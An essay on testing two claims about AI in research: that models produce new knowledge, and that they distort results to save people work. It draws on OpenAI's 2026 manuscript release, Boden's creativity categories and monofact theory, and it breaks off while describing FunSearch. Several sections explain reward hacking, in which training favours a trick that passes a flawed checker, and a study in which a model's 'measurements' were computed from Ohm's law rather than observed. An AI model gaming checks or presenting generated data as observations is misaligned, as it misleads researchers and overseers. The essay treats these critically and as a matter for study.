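# Can AI systems produce new knowledge, and do they distort results to save people work? How to test both claims

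## What the two claims say, and the terms needed to test them

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, published 722 mathematics manuscripts that one of its unreleased AI models had produced. The next day it withdrew three of them because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).

People make two claims about AI systems in research. The discovery claim is that AI systems can produce scientific or mathematical knowledge that nobody had before, rather than merely recombine their training data. The effort claim is that a system meant to save people work will produce results that look acceptable but are falsified. Neither claim implies or excludes the other, and the same system might both prove a new theorem and return an invented calculation.

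The claims also need different amounts of evidence. One good case is enough to show that AI systems can produce new knowledge, but one bad case, however well documented, does not show that they tend to distort results to save people work. Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave its model roughly 4,000 problems and sorted the manuscripts into 372 groups, some of which may contain several proofs of one result or consequences of it. A handful of sound and new theorems among them would be enough for the discovery claim, but would be very little evidence of how far to trust the model's next answer.

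### What counts as new knowledge

New knowledge is a claim that is true, is supported by proof or evidence, and was not previously known. A result can fail any one of these conditions separately. The withdrawn manuscripts lacked support because the sign error broke an argument in one of them and a construction on which the other two depended. The statements they were meant to prove may still be true. In experimental science, the evidence for a claim can look good even though the claim is false, because an experiment is not conclusive in the way a valid proof is. Anything a system proposes, such as a proof, a formula or a hypothesis, is therefore only a candidate until a checker (a program, an experiment, another model or a person) has accepted it, and checkers also make mistakes.

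Many philosophers would add that somebody must believe a claim before it counts as knowledge. The definition above leaves out belief so that researchers can judge an AI system's work, such as a proof, without first settling whether machines have minds.

The condition that nobody previously knew the claim causes the most confusion, because "new" has several meanings. *Computer Models of Creativity* (Boden, 2009) separates two of them. An idea is psychologically new if it is new to the person who generated it, even if others had it before, and historically new if nobody has had it before. AI systems add a level between these, because the user may not know what the system or the literature already contains.

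A result that is new only to the system is a rediscovery. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes BACON, a 1980s program that searched numerical data for equations that fit and arrived at forms of well-known scientific laws. Nobody learned a new law from it, but King values it for showing that a machine could carry out part of the process of discovery.

Results that are new only to the user are easy to mistake for discoveries. Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, announced that the company's GPT-5 model had solved ten open Erdős problems, questions that the mathematician Paul Erdős left behind. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists them, replied that "open" there meant only that he knew of no solution. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, GPT-5 had found published work that Bloom had missed,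 which was useful to him but not new.

A later result is much more likely to be new to everyone. The unit distance problem is to find the largest number of pairs that can be exactly one unit apart among a given number of points in the plane. OpenAI reports that a general-purpose model disproved a longstanding conjecture about this problem by constructing an infinite family of examples, and that outside mathematicians checked the proof.

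A claim that an idea is new to everyone is always provisional, because a single earlier paper would refute it and even a long search can't prove that no such paper exists. Boden (1994), in *Precis of The creative mind*, points out that historians keep finding people who had an idea before the famous person credited with it, and that whether a record survives depends on accidents such as floods, fashions and wars.

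### Combining, exploring and changing the framework

A sceptic can accept that a result is new to everyone and still object that the system only rearranged existing material. Boden's other distinction, among three ways new ideas arise, helps clarify this objection.

Combining puts familiar ideas together in an unfamiliar way. Boden's example is the Bohr–Rutherford model, which pictures the atom as a small solar system. Exploring means finding things that the rules of an accepted framework already allow. Chemists do this when they work through the possible molecules of a given type, and Boden notes in *Creativity in a Nutshell* that in some sub-areas they have identified every one. Changing the framework means altering or dropping one of its rules. Under the rule that all organic molecules are basically strings of carbon atoms, benzene could not be a ring. The chemist Friedrich von Kekulé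 proposed that it was one, which opened up the field of aromatic chemistry, whose molecules the old rule had made unthinkable.

*Universe of Thoughts* (2025) builds a reasoning method for language models on this scheme and restates it in terms of search. Combining changes where the material for a solution comes from. Exploring changes the candidate solution but keeps the rules fixed, and transforming changes the rules that determine which candidates are allowed. Boden concedes that the border between exploring and transforming is not sharp. Any rule change, even a trivial one, makes something possible that was not possible before, so a judge still has to decide whether the change was superficial or fundamental.

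How an idea arose does not determine whether anyone had it before, though the phrase "merely recombine" tends to obscure this. In 1986 Don Swanson connected separate bodies of medical literature on fish oil, blood viscosity and Raynaud's syndrome, a disorder of the circulation in the fingers and toes. Every ingredient was already in print, but no publication had directly linked fish oil to the syndrome, and King describes the link as a new hypothesis. It was new even though it came from recombination, and it still needed testing. Boden adds that historically creative scientists mostly do exploration, and that even Crick and Watson spent most of their time exploring the space that their rare moments of transformation had created. Someone who denies that AI systems produce new knowledge on the grounds that they only combine or explore would have to deny that most working scientists produce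 it too.

The unit distance result belongs somewhere between combining and exploring. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that the mathematical tools were not novel, although their use in this area appears to be. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work in mathematics, conceded that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming", which limits the kind of novelty involved but does not weaken the disproof.

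Whether AI systems can change a framework is much more contested. van der Schaar Lab's *Creativity in Machine Learning*, which summarises a white paper, argues that present models can recombine ideas and search deeply within a defined problem but struggle to revise the problem itself because of how developers train them. *Disclosure and dissolution* (2026) argues that the scheme is outdated, because Boden built it around a human creator and its vocabulary now mostly helps academics keep regarding AI as a tool. This objection has some merit. In 2009 Boden thought combining was the hardest of the three for a computer, because no program had anything like an adult's store of concepts, and language models trained on vast amounts of text have since weakened that premise. But a judge can still use the scheme to ask whether a rule changed, and which one, without deciding whether machines are "really"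 creative, which Boden treated as a philosophical question without a clear answer.

### How the systems and one of the checkers work

A language model is a program with a very large number of adjustable values, often billions. Its developers train it on text. At each position the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and training adjusts the values to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. It does this by minimising the average of a penalty, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to that token. The penalty is almost zero when *p* is close to 1 and large when *p* is close to 0. After training on enough text, the model can continue almost any passage plausibly. What it has learned at this stage comes from documents that existed before some date, its knowledge cutoff, which is why people readily raise the recombination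 objection.

Developers then usually add reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, a checker scores each attempt, and the procedure adjusts the values so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. The score might come from comparing the final answer with a known one, running tests on computer code, or asking a person for a rating. Nobody needs to have already written a successful attempt, so this stage could in principle lead a model to solutions that its training text did not contain.

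The same feature has a drawback, because the score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the developers want, and the adjustment depends on the score alone. Suppose that sound work on some type of problem passes the checker 30 times in 100, and a trick that the checker cannot detect passes 90 times. If the model happens to use the trick often enough for this difference to affect the adjustment, training will favour the trick, even though nobody wanted it to.

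King uses the textbook definition of an agent as something that perceives its environment and takes actions designed to maximise its chance of achieving its goals. In current practice, an agent is usually a language model running in a loop with tools. It searches, writes and runs code, reads the output and chooses the next step. King distinguishes an assistant, which supports research under close human direction, from an agentic scientific system, which plans and executes multi-step computational work. He reserves "AI Scientist" for systems that also form hypotheses, test them and revise them in light of the results, with some specified degree of autonomy. Writing a research paper is not enough to qualify a language model as an AI Scientist. These differences matter for both claims because an agent that runs its own code has more ways to find something out than a model that only answers questions,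 and more ways to go wrong without anyone noticing.

Lean is a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical proof. A person or a model first translates the definitions, the statement and the argument into Lean, which is called formalisation. Lean then checks that the conclusion follows from the premises by the permitted rules, but it does not check that the formal statement means the same as the original. For example, if a theorem is about all whole numbers and the Lean version covers only the even ones, a correct proof of the Lean version does not prove the theorem.

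Lean also cannot show whether a result is new. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that about 42% of the main results in the October release had a Lean version, and notes that formalisation helps to verify logical consistency but is not enough to establish novelty or importance.

### Three readings of the effort claim

The effort claim is harder to test than the discovery claim, partly because people use the same words for three different statements. It helps to first separate falsification from error, such as a wrong sign in a proof. A result is falsified when its presentation misrepresents how it came about or what supports it, for instance when a paper reports an experiment that never took place.

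On the most literal reading, the system aims to save people work and falsifies results to do so. This goal is easily confused with the company's. A company may sell a system to save people work even though its training rewarded test scores and included nothing about anyone's workload. To support the literal reading, an experimenter would have to keep the task and the checker fixed, vary only the amount of work a person stands to save, and find that falsification rises with that amount. No source on the October release or on OpenAI's earlier mathematical results shows a system with such a goal. These sources are accounts of mathematics, not tests for such a goal, so the lack of evidence should not be treated as a negative finding.

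On another reading, the system finds the easiest way to pass the checker, and saving people work plays no part. Researchers call this reward hacking, and the example of the trick that passes 90 times in 100 shows how it happens. This reading has the firmest basis in principle, because it follows from how reinforcement learning works wherever the checker has a gap. Whether a particular system did this in a particular case still has to be tested, most naturally by comparing the checker's verdict with that of a stricter check that was not used in training. The withdrawn manuscripts are not evidence of reward hacking, because an ordinary mistake can produce the same wrong proof as a gamed check, and nothing in Retraction Watch's account suggests gaming.

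The remaining reading is that people stop checking work that a system has done for them, and so miss false results that a more careful reader would have caught. This can happen even if the system took no shortcuts. Testing this reading requires observing people, for example by counting how many planted errors they catch with and without the system's help.

The October release offers only hints about whether people are giving up checks they used to make. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that a company representative put the share of results published without full verification at about 50%. That shows the company publishing before it had finished checking, not people abandoning earlier checks. OpenAI also told reporters that its own audit had found the errors. Some outsiders looked at the papers too. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios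 matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, went through thirty manuscripts in his field and found seven of them relevant and only one formally verified in Lean. The Erdős announcement is somewhat better evidence that people are checking less, since other OpenAI researchers repeated Weil's claim before Bloom corrected it. But it is one episode, and people passed on exciting claims unchecked long before they had language models.

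### The questions in order

Someone who has to judge a claimed result does best to begin with its provenance, the record of how it came about, because this determines what the later checks must look for. A model that could search the web, for instance, calls for a different test of novelty from one that could not. The advisory panel of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted had urged AI companies to disclose the model, the prompts and the computing power behind a result, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. In October OpenAI gave estimates of the computing power but did not publish the prompts, as International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* notes. The questions are then:

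1. How did the result come about, and who or what chose the problem, made the attempts, selected among them and wrote up the outcome?
2. Is it new to everyone, or only to the system or its user?
3. Is it true, and does the proof or evidence support the claim as stated?
4. Did the system do the work that the check was meant to measure, or only satisfy the check?
5. Which competent person looked at the result, and at which parts of it?

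## Whether a system trained on existing text can go beyond it

These questions arise only if an AI system can produce a result that is both new and true, which several critics deny. They argue that a system trained on existing text can only return what the text already contains, so any output that looks new will turn out to be old or wrong. OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture is evidence against the broadest version of this view, but the critics' arguments may still hold for some kinds of discovery.

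### Consequences that nobody has drawn

The oldest of these arguments comes from Ada Lovelace's 1843 notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer that Charles Babbage designed but never built. She wrote that the machine could not originate anything and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Applied to a language model, her argument is that people supplied both the training procedure and the text, so anything the model produces originates with them.

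Alan Turing replied to Lovelace in 1950, in "Computing Machinery and Intelligence", that machines often took him by surprise. He attributed the opposite view to the false assumption that a mind that knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it. For example, the axioms that mathematicians adopted in the early twentieth century already implied Fermat's Last Theorem, but nobody proved it until the 1990s. Most human originality would also fail Lovelace's standard, and Turing asked how anyone could be certain that his own original work had not simply grown from what his teachers taught him.

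Turing's reply shows that derived results can be new, but not that they are worth having. RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years Whether Large Language Models Can Make New Scientific Discoveries* (2025) points out that anyone can get a new fact by joining several well-known ones in a simple logical chain, but that finding an interesting and important one is hard. In June 2025, its author knew of no language model that had produced a new concept comparable to Kekulé's ring. The later unit distance result goes well beyond a simple chain, but it is a disproof rather than a new concept.

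### Whether computation can add information

Lovelace's objection also has a mathematical form. Let *W* be whatever in the world gave rise to some data *X*, and let *Y* be anything that a computation makes out of *X*. The mutual information I(*Y*; *W*) measures how much knowing *Y* reduces uncertainty about *W*. The data processing inequality is then

I(*Y*; *W*) ≤ I(*X*; *W*).

If *Y* is computed from *X* alone, it carries no more information about the world than *X* does, no matter how it is computed. Similarly, if K(*x*) is the length of the shortest program that outputs *x*, applying a function *f* to *x* can raise this length by at most the length of a program for *f*, plus a constant. If *X* is all the text that a model trained on and *Y* is its output, the model seems to add nothing.

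Both results are theorems, so a reply has to dispute what they imply about discovery. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, argue that both measures assume an observer with unlimited computing power, who can work out everything that follows from the data. Such an observer would learn almost nothing from AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman play at chess using only the rules and its own learning algorithm, because both are short. An observer with limited computing power learns very little about good chess openings from a description of the algorithm, but a great deal from the result of running it for thousands of hours on specialised chips.

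Finzi and colleagues therefore define information relative to a time limit *T*. Among all the probability models *P* that run within *T*, they take the one that minimises

(length of *P*) + (average length of the data when encoded with the help of *P*).

The first term at this minimum is the data's *epiplexity*, the structure that the limited observer can extract. The second is what still looks random to that observer. The area between a model's loss curve (its prediction penalty plotted over training) and its final loss gives a rough estimate of epiplexity. If the loss keeps falling for a long time, the model is learning a lot of structure.

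Researchers tested this on cellular automata, which are rows of on/off cells where a fixed rule sets each cell's next state from its current state and those of its two neighbours. They trained language models to predict the state of a 64-cell row after 48 steps. With rule 15 in the standard list, the models learned quickly and there was little to learn. With rule 30, they made no progress because they could not distinguish its output from random noise. With rule 54, the loss kept falling slowly as the models picked up more structure. The three programs are about equally short and do the same amount of computing, so whether computation creates something learnable depends on the process.

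Another of their experiments tests the idea that a model can only imitate whatever produced its data. A simple program generated sequences of eight symbols using a table of the probabilities that one symbol follows another. The researchers gave the model only part of the table, so to predict well it had to work out the rest from the sequence. The model learned to do this, although the program that generated the data contained no such procedure. Finzi and colleagues compare this to reading a murder mystery, an example they take from Ilya Sutskever. To predict the culprit's name, a reader has to infer it from the clues, whereas the author may simply have picked the culprit first.

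This answers the claim that computing can never add anything, but it does not show that models make discoveries. Epiplexity measures how much structure a model has absorbed, and the paper stresses that a high value does not guarantee success on any particular new task. Epiplexity also does not measure whether people already knew that structure.

The data processing inequality still limits what a system can learn from existing text about some questions. If two hypotheses about a drug fit all existing text equally well, no amount of computing on that text will show which is true. An experiment can, because its outcome is not a function of the text, so a system that receives the outcome has more than *X* to work with. A proof checker's verdict does follow from the axioms, so an observer with unlimited computing power would learn nothing from it, but everyone else can use it to find out whether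 a proposed proof works. The information argument therefore does not rule out a model finding new mathematics with a proof checker. For claims about the natural world, it is a good reason to ask where the observations came from.

### Beliefs that run ahead of the data

Felin and Holweg (2024) argue in *Theory Is All You Need* that language models are largely backward-looking and imitative, because their output depends on the conditional probabilities in their training text. People can hold a belief that the available data do not yet support, which they call a "data-belief asymmetry", and then run experiments that produce new data. Their main example is heavier-than-air flight. Another, quoted in *A Review of “Theory Is All You Need” by Felin and Holwig*, is a language model trained in 1633, the year the Inquisition tried Galileo. They expect the model to reject Galileo's claim that the Earth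 moves, because the word patterns in its training text would overwhelmingly favor a stationary Earth.

They support the contrast by comparing how models and children learn language. By their estimate, early 2024 models were trained on about 13 trillion tokens, which would take a person over 164,000 years to read. A child hears about 36.5 million words in its first five years, roughly 350,000 times fewer. This is good evidence that people and models learn differently, but much weaker evidence about whether models can make discoveries, since a learner that needs far more text might still reach a result nobody has reached.

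The 1633 example is probably right about the model's most likely answer, but a model can also produce less likely ones. Copernicus and Kepler had already published their arguments for a moving Earth, so a model trained on the books of the time would give the idea some probability. Suppose 2 in 100 of its sampled accounts of the planets put the Sun at the centre. Taking the majority view would discard them, but comparing each account with the phases of Venus, which Galileo had seen through his telescope, would keep them and rule out the traditional Earth-centred system. Tycho Brahe's compromise, in which the planets circle the Sun and the Sun circles the Earth, would also pass, so this test alone would not settle the matter. Reinforcement learning makes use of rare successes in the same way.

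Most educated people in 1633 had access to much the same books as Galileo and thought that the Earth stood still. Galileo differed from them partly because he had new data and partly because he was willing to pursue a minority view. Felin and Holweg's argument is strongest on this second point, because somebody has to decide which unpopular idea deserves an expensive test. A system can try every idea when a test costs almost nothing, as with a short computer program, but not when each test means building an aircraft. A good theory of why an attempt might work is much more valuable when tests are expensive. Researchers can study whether a model would propose a moving Earth by using models trained only on old text.

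### The jump to new axioms

Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, concedes more to the machines and makes a narrower objection. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, builds on a letter in which Einstein described discovery as a cycle. Sense experience prompts an intuitive jump to axioms, and logical deduction from the axioms then gives consequences that people can test. Zahavy combines this with the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's division of reasoning into three kinds:

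- *Deduction* applies a rule to a case and derives the result.
- *Induction* infers a rule from many cases and their results.
- *Abduction* infers a case, or a new rule, that would explain a surprising result.

Zahavy thinks that language models have mastered induction and are quickly mastering deduction, but that they lack a mechanism for abduction.

Zahavy's evidence is the history of general relativity. When Einstein began work on it in 1907, experiments had confirmed to about one part in a billion that the mass which resists acceleration equals the mass on which gravity acts. Newton's theory had one known anomaly, a small shift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers attributed to an undiscovered planet, Vulcan. A program that learns by induction, reducing its prediction errors, would therefore have had almost no errors to reduce. Zahavy argues that such a program might not have preferred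 relativity for its simplicity either, because the theory looks simple only in retrospect, and a program looking for short descriptions might well have added Vulcan rather than adopt an unfamiliar geometry. Deduction could not have supplied the axioms, since it has to start from them. Einstein found his by imagining physical situations, such as ones in which acceleration mimics gravity. Zahavy concludes that AI systems would need physically consistent world models, simulations that connect symbols to something like sensory experience.

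However, Zahavy accepts that a modern language model could plausibly derive general relativity if it started with Einstein's physical assumptions. In 1913 Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann came very close to the right equations but rejected them because they wrongly concluded that the equations did not reduce to Newton's law in weak, static fields, a mistake that delayed them by two years. Zahavy thinks current systems could in principle find such an error by trying different subsets of the assumptions. He also thinks an AI could plausibly notice that the constant speed of light in Maxwell's equations conflicts with Newton's absolute time. He even counts modelling a theory of gravity on Maxwell's theory as deduction.

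Zahavy's concessions leave the choice of axioms as the only step he thinks a model cannot take, and his argument for this is not conclusive. The point about missing prediction errors applies to a program that learns from observations of planets. A language model learns from text, and the physics texts of 1907 contained Maxwell's theory and Ernst Mach's criticisms of Newton as well as measurements. Once trained, it does not need a failed prediction to work on a contradiction someone asks it to resolve. It could propose many sets of axioms and keep those that reproduce both Newton's law and Mercury's orbit. Nobody has shown that a model would come up with Einstein's axioms this way, so Zahavy may be right. But one historical case and the way current models work are not enough to establish the permanent, structural limit he infers from them.

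Researchers can also directly test abduction, the ability to infer hidden hypotheses that explain observed behaviour. *LLMs Can See the Smoke but not the Fire* (Steiglechner, Mahler and Lohmann, 2026) introduces a test of this ability called Elenchos and describes the ability as poorly understood in language models. Even if models turn out to be bad at it, that would limit only part of the discovery claim, because a theorem proved from accepted axioms is new knowledge if nobody knew it before.

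### Recombination in people and in models

Einstein's work also relied on recombination. He needed a mathematics of curved spaces, and with Grossmann's help he took it from existing geometry. *The Alien Space of Science* (Artiles, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) cites Einstein's phrase "combinatory play", the writer Arthur Koestler and Boden in tracing the view that new ideas recombine old ones.

The criticism that language models recombine ideas too cautiously is more useful than the criticism that they merely recombine them. Artiles and colleagues argue that models asked for novel ideas tend to join concepts that are already fashionable, because these dominate the literature. They therefore built a system to search for less obvious combinations. From 16,068 papers about language models, they extracted 273 recurring building blocks, such as a technique or a way of evaluating a system, which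 can form more than 3.3 million groups of three. One model scores how plausibly a group could appear together in a paper, and another scores how likely existing communities of authors are to think of it. The system favours plausible groups that no community is well placed to propose.

To test these scores, the researchers rebuilt the system from pre-2025 data and compared its choices with papers published in 2025. It selected less than 1% of the possible combinations and recovered those in the new papers at 35.9 times the rate expected by chance. For combinations the researchers class as strictly novel, giving more weight to unavailability raised the rate to 3.24 times chance. Old literature therefore contains usable information about where research will go next, though apparently much less about its most original directions. Somebody still has to do the research on any promising combination.

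### How often a model should produce something new and true

None of these arguments is quantitative. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) try to supply a number in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*. They adapt a theory that Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala developed to explain hallucination, the production of fluent but false statements.

Suppose a training set has *N* documents, each stating one fact. A *monofact* is a fact that appears exactly once, and the monofact rate μ is the number of monofacts divided by *N*. If 1,000 documents contain 100 monofacts, μ is 0.10. This rate approximates the missing mass, which is the probability that the next document will state a fact that is not in the training set. Similarly, a birdwatcher who has seen many species only once should expect to find more, while one who has seen every species on their list dozens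 of times has probably found nearly all of them.

A model is calibrated here if the probability it gives a statement equals the average real probability of all the statements it gives that same probability. Such a model can't give all its probability to facts it has seen, because the missing mass belongs to facts it hasn't seen. If μ is 0.10, about a tenth of its output should be unseen statements. Kalai and Vempala assumed that false statements vastly outnumber true ones and that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. Nearly all the unseen statements the model produces must then be false, so a well-calibrated model hallucinates at about the monofact rate or more. Under these assumptions, discovery is practically impossible for any learning method.

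Uzunoglu and colleagues replace the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. They divide these statements into a *frontier* of plausible conjectures and a remainder of arbitrary statements, and keep the old assumption only for the remainder. Given the training data, each frontier statement has a probability between α and β of being true.

The share of a model's frontier output that is true is a weighted average of those probabilities, so it also lies between α and β. The expected ratio of true statements (discoveries) to false ones (hallucinations) therefore lies between α/(1−α) and β/(1−β). If α is 0.1 and β is 0.3, the model will produce between one discovery for every nine hallucinations and three for every seven. A model could improve the ratio by proposing only conjectures that are almost certain, but according to the paper this would favour incremental science.

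Two theorems then limit the probability that a single output is a discovery. CE stands for the calibration error, and ρ for the share of the model's unseen output that goes to arbitrary statements and is therefore wasted. Without the sampling terms, the limits are:

ceiling = β × (μ + CE)

floor = α × (1 − ρ) × (μ − CE)

The sampling terms allow for chance in which documents ended up in the training set, and they loosen both limits. At 95% confidence and with a million documents, they change the brackets by only about 0.004 and 0.005. With 10,000 documents, the changes would be about 0.035 and 0.054, too large to ignore. The floor has one more term, which becomes negligible when false statements vastly outnumber true ones.

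If μ = 0.10, CE = 0.02, α = 0.1 and β = 0.3, and half the unseen output is wasted (ρ = 0.5), the ceiling is 0.3 × 0.12 = 0.036. The floor is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.08 = 0.004, or one discovery in about 250 independent samples. The ceiling formula does not include ρ, and a model could reach the ceiling only if it wasted nothing. The table shows what 1,000 samples would contain on average in each case.

| Kind of statement | At the floor | At the ceiling |
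|---|---|---|
| Already in the training data | 920 | 880 |
| New and true | 4 | 36 |
| New, plausible and false | 36 | 84 |
| New, arbitrary and false | 40 | 0 |

At the floor, only 4 of the 80 new statements are true, so a person who believed all of them would be wrong 95% of the time. Someone with a reliable checker can reject the false ones, so the low rate means that finding a true one needs more computing time. They have about a 63% chance of getting at least one discovery from 250 samples and about a 98% chance from 1,000.

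The checker has to be very good, though. If it accepted every true statement and rejected 95% of the false ones, it would let through 4 true statements and on average 3.8 false ones, so nearly half of the new statements it accepted would be wrong. If it rejected 99.9% of the false ones, about 98% of those it accepted would be true. This helps explain why mathematics, where a computer can check a proof step by step, is a favourable field for these systems.

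The theory treats each document as stating a single fact. It also assumes that the training data contain no false statements, but the scientific literature does contain some. Another requirement is that no group of statements the model treats alike includes both frontier statements and ones already seen. By the paper's own account, α and β are difficult to estimate in practice, so nobody can yet calculate the limits for a real model. Most importantly, the theory assumes that a frontier exists and that α is greater than zero. A sceptic like Zahavy could accept every step and reply that new axioms do not lie on any frontier that the training text defines. The theory does establish that the usual argument from hallucination is incomplete, because the same tendency to go beyond the training data can produce both false statements and true ones.

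### Two experiments on the theory

Uzunoglu and colleagues tested the central prediction, that more monofacts in training should lead to more discoveries, in two fields. They further trained two openly available models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and Google's gemma-3-12b-it, on data sets with monofact rates set at values from 0 to 1.

In the materials experiment, the researchers trained on the November 2024 version of the Materials Project, a large database of materials, and tested on formulas that first appeared in the September 2025 version, after both models' knowledge cutoffs. The model received the chemical elements, some required properties and a description of the crystal structure with the atoms' identities removed, and had to name the exact formula. Here a monofact was a set of elements that appeared only once in the training data. The first stage of training used 10,000 examples, and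 the second used 4,000 more that included reasoning written by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.

With 16 attempts per question, gpt-oss-20b found the right formula for 21.3% of the test materials when the monofact rate was 0, 22.5% when it was 0.5 and 27.8% when it was 1. When the researchers withheld the crystal structure, the figures were 13.9%, 15.3% and 20.6%. Between monofact rates of 0 and 1, accuracy rose by 6.5 percentage points with the structure and 6.7 without it, so the structural hints do not explain the gain.

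In the genomics experiment, the model received a DNA sequence of 200 bases and a target change in its regulatory activity in three types of human cell, and had to find the single edit that produced this change. A training sequence counted as a monofact if it shared no stretch of more than 150 bases with any other. The first stage used 20,000 examples and the second 4,000, and the researchers tested the models on examples held out at random. Discoveries again rose with the monofact rate for both models at both stages.

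Further tests strengthen the explanation. Data with a high monofact rate is usually also more varied, so the researchers built training sets that all contained 10,000 examples from the same 5,000 sets of elements and varied only how many appeared once. Discoveries still increased with the monofact rate. When they repeated the same data three or five times, calibration got worse at high monofact rates and the relationship disappeared, as the theory predicts. Training on genomics alone did not give the models a comparable ability to find materials.

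The effect is modest. Even without monofacts in the added training data, the model found more than a fifth of the formulas, so most of its success came from other sources, such as its earlier training and the information in the question. The results also match the theory only partly. On held-out materials from the same database version as the training data, discoveries and hallucinations rose together, as predicted. On the newer materials, nearly all the output was unseen at every monofact rate, and at higher rates discoveries replaced some of the hallucinations. The paper attributes this to differences between the old and new materials, which the theorems do not cover.

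The experiments also involved "discovery" only in a limited sense. The formulas were new to the models but were already in a database when the researchers ran the test, so neither experiment produced new knowledge. Both do show that a model can reach specific correct answers that were not in its training data, contrary to the simplest form of the recombination objection.

### What one diode circuit can show

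In *The Novelty Horizon, H_N*, Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua (2026) reach the opposite conclusion, that a language model cannot generate valid scientific data for a task beyond its "novelty horizon". They place a task beyond this horizon if it falls outside the range spanned by the training examples, needs causal reasoning that the model's learned correlations do not contain, or depends on information newer than the model's training data.

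They tested this with one electrical experiment on a circuit in which diodes limit the voltage. In one condition, they gave a language model only the basic circuit values and had it write a program to generate the measurements. In another, they also gave it the full procedure, including the components and how the experimenters averaged their readings. They then compared both sets of generated data with real measurements.

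Both attempts failed clearly. In the real data, voltage, current and resistance deviated from Ohm's law by about 0.006 ohms, because each measurement contains its own noise. In the generated data the deviation was about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ ohms, the size of a computer's rounding error, so the program had evidently calculated one quantity from the others. The full procedure did not help. The guided data stayed entirely below 0.3 volts, where the circuit behaves simply, so they missed the behaviour the experiment was about, and they contained far too many extreme values. When the researchers asked the model for numbers directly, without a program, the results were bad in different ways.

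Kimuya and colleagues conclude that language models cannot produce valid data beyond the horizon whatever the prompt. One experiment can't support that conclusion, because a different model, or a prompt that asked for independent noise in each measurement, might have done better. They also state that the circuit meets all three of their conditions, so we can't tell from the result which one caused the failure. The condition about range is doubtful. They define the range as all possible blends of the training examples, and when examples have many features, almost every new one falls outside it, including many that models handle well. The condition about dates is too broad. A model can't determine the result of an election held after its training, but Uzunoglu and colleagues' models found formulas that were added to the database after the models were trained, because the regularities of chemistry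 had not changed.

The task is an odd test of discovery, because a physicist who had never run the experiment could not write down its exact readings either. The physicist would be expected to predict the circuit's behaviour and then measure it. The model's failure to predict the behaviour above 0.3 volts does count against it, but the missing noise mainly shows that nobody measured anything. The study is therefore more useful as a warning about evidence. Numbers that a model generates are not observations, even when they look like them, and a perfect fit between quantities supposedly measured separately is a reason to ask for the original readings.

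## How the result was reached, and who contributed what

Kimuya and colleagues could explain their suspicious readings because they knew how the model had produced them. People judging a claimed discovery seldom know that much. They usually start with a headline that an AI has solved a famous problem, which combines a claim about mathematics with a claim about who did the work. A proof can be correct and new even if an expert supplied its main idea, but it is then poor evidence of what the system can do. Separating the two claims requires knowing how the result was reached and who contributed what.

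### The record to ask for

The table breaks the history of a result into steps and gives, for each one, the document that would settle what happened.

| Step | What to find out | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of problem | Who picked it, when and why | A dated list of problems from before the first attempt |
| Prompt | Everything the system received, including hints and follow-ups | The full text of all prompts, and a log of the tools and pages the system used |
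| Runs | How many attempts, on how many problems, at what cost | A log of every run, including failures |
| Checking | What accepted or rejected candidates, and whether the system saw the verdicts | The checker's code, or the reviewers' names and reports |
| Selection | Who decided which candidates to pursue and publish | All the candidates, and the rule for choosing among them |
| Write-up | Who turned the output into the published text | The raw output and the later drafts |

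Human help in follow-up prompts is easy to overlook. If a mathematician reads five failed attempts and replies that the third looks promising, the system has received an expert judgement, even though nobody gave it a formula. It was therefore useful that OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), on an earlier set of research problems, came with an appendix on the staff's manual interactions with the models.

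Details about costs and failures also get lost between the original document and the press. In August 2026 OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, with results from an early version of its Astra model. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes the company as saying that the tokens needed to find the solutions cost roughly $2,000, and Science Media Centre Spain's *OpenAI announces the results of ten mathematical research problems* also treats this as the total. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) understood the figure as a little under $2,000 per problem, which would make the total up to ten times as high. He also noted that OpenAI had not said how many problems it spent that much on without success. People prepared the manuscripts with the help of the same model.

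A log kept at the time is better evidence than an executive's recollection at a press briefing, and it is better still if an outsider holds a copy. If other people can rerun the system, they do not have to rely on anyone's records.

### Program search with an automatic checker

Who contributed what is easiest to see when researchers can write the whole problem as a computer program. Romera-Paredes and colleagues at Google DeepMind did this with FunSearch, which they described in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2023). One of their problems was to find the largest possible cap set, a set of points with no three on a line. Each point has eight coordinates, each of which is 0, 1 or 2, and lines wrap around from 2 back to 0. The largest cap set anyone had found contained 496 of the 3⁸ = 6,561 points.

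FunSearch works in a loop:

1. The researchers write an evaluator that runs a candidate program and scores it, in this case by the size of the cap set it builds. They also write the fixed part of the program, which goes through the points in order of priority and adds each one that does not complete a line.
2. The system takes earlier programs that scored well from a database and puts them into a prompt in order of score.
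3. A language model writes a new version of the only function that may change, the one that assigns the priorities.
4. The evaluator runs the result. The system throws away programs that crash or break the rules and stores the others with their scores.
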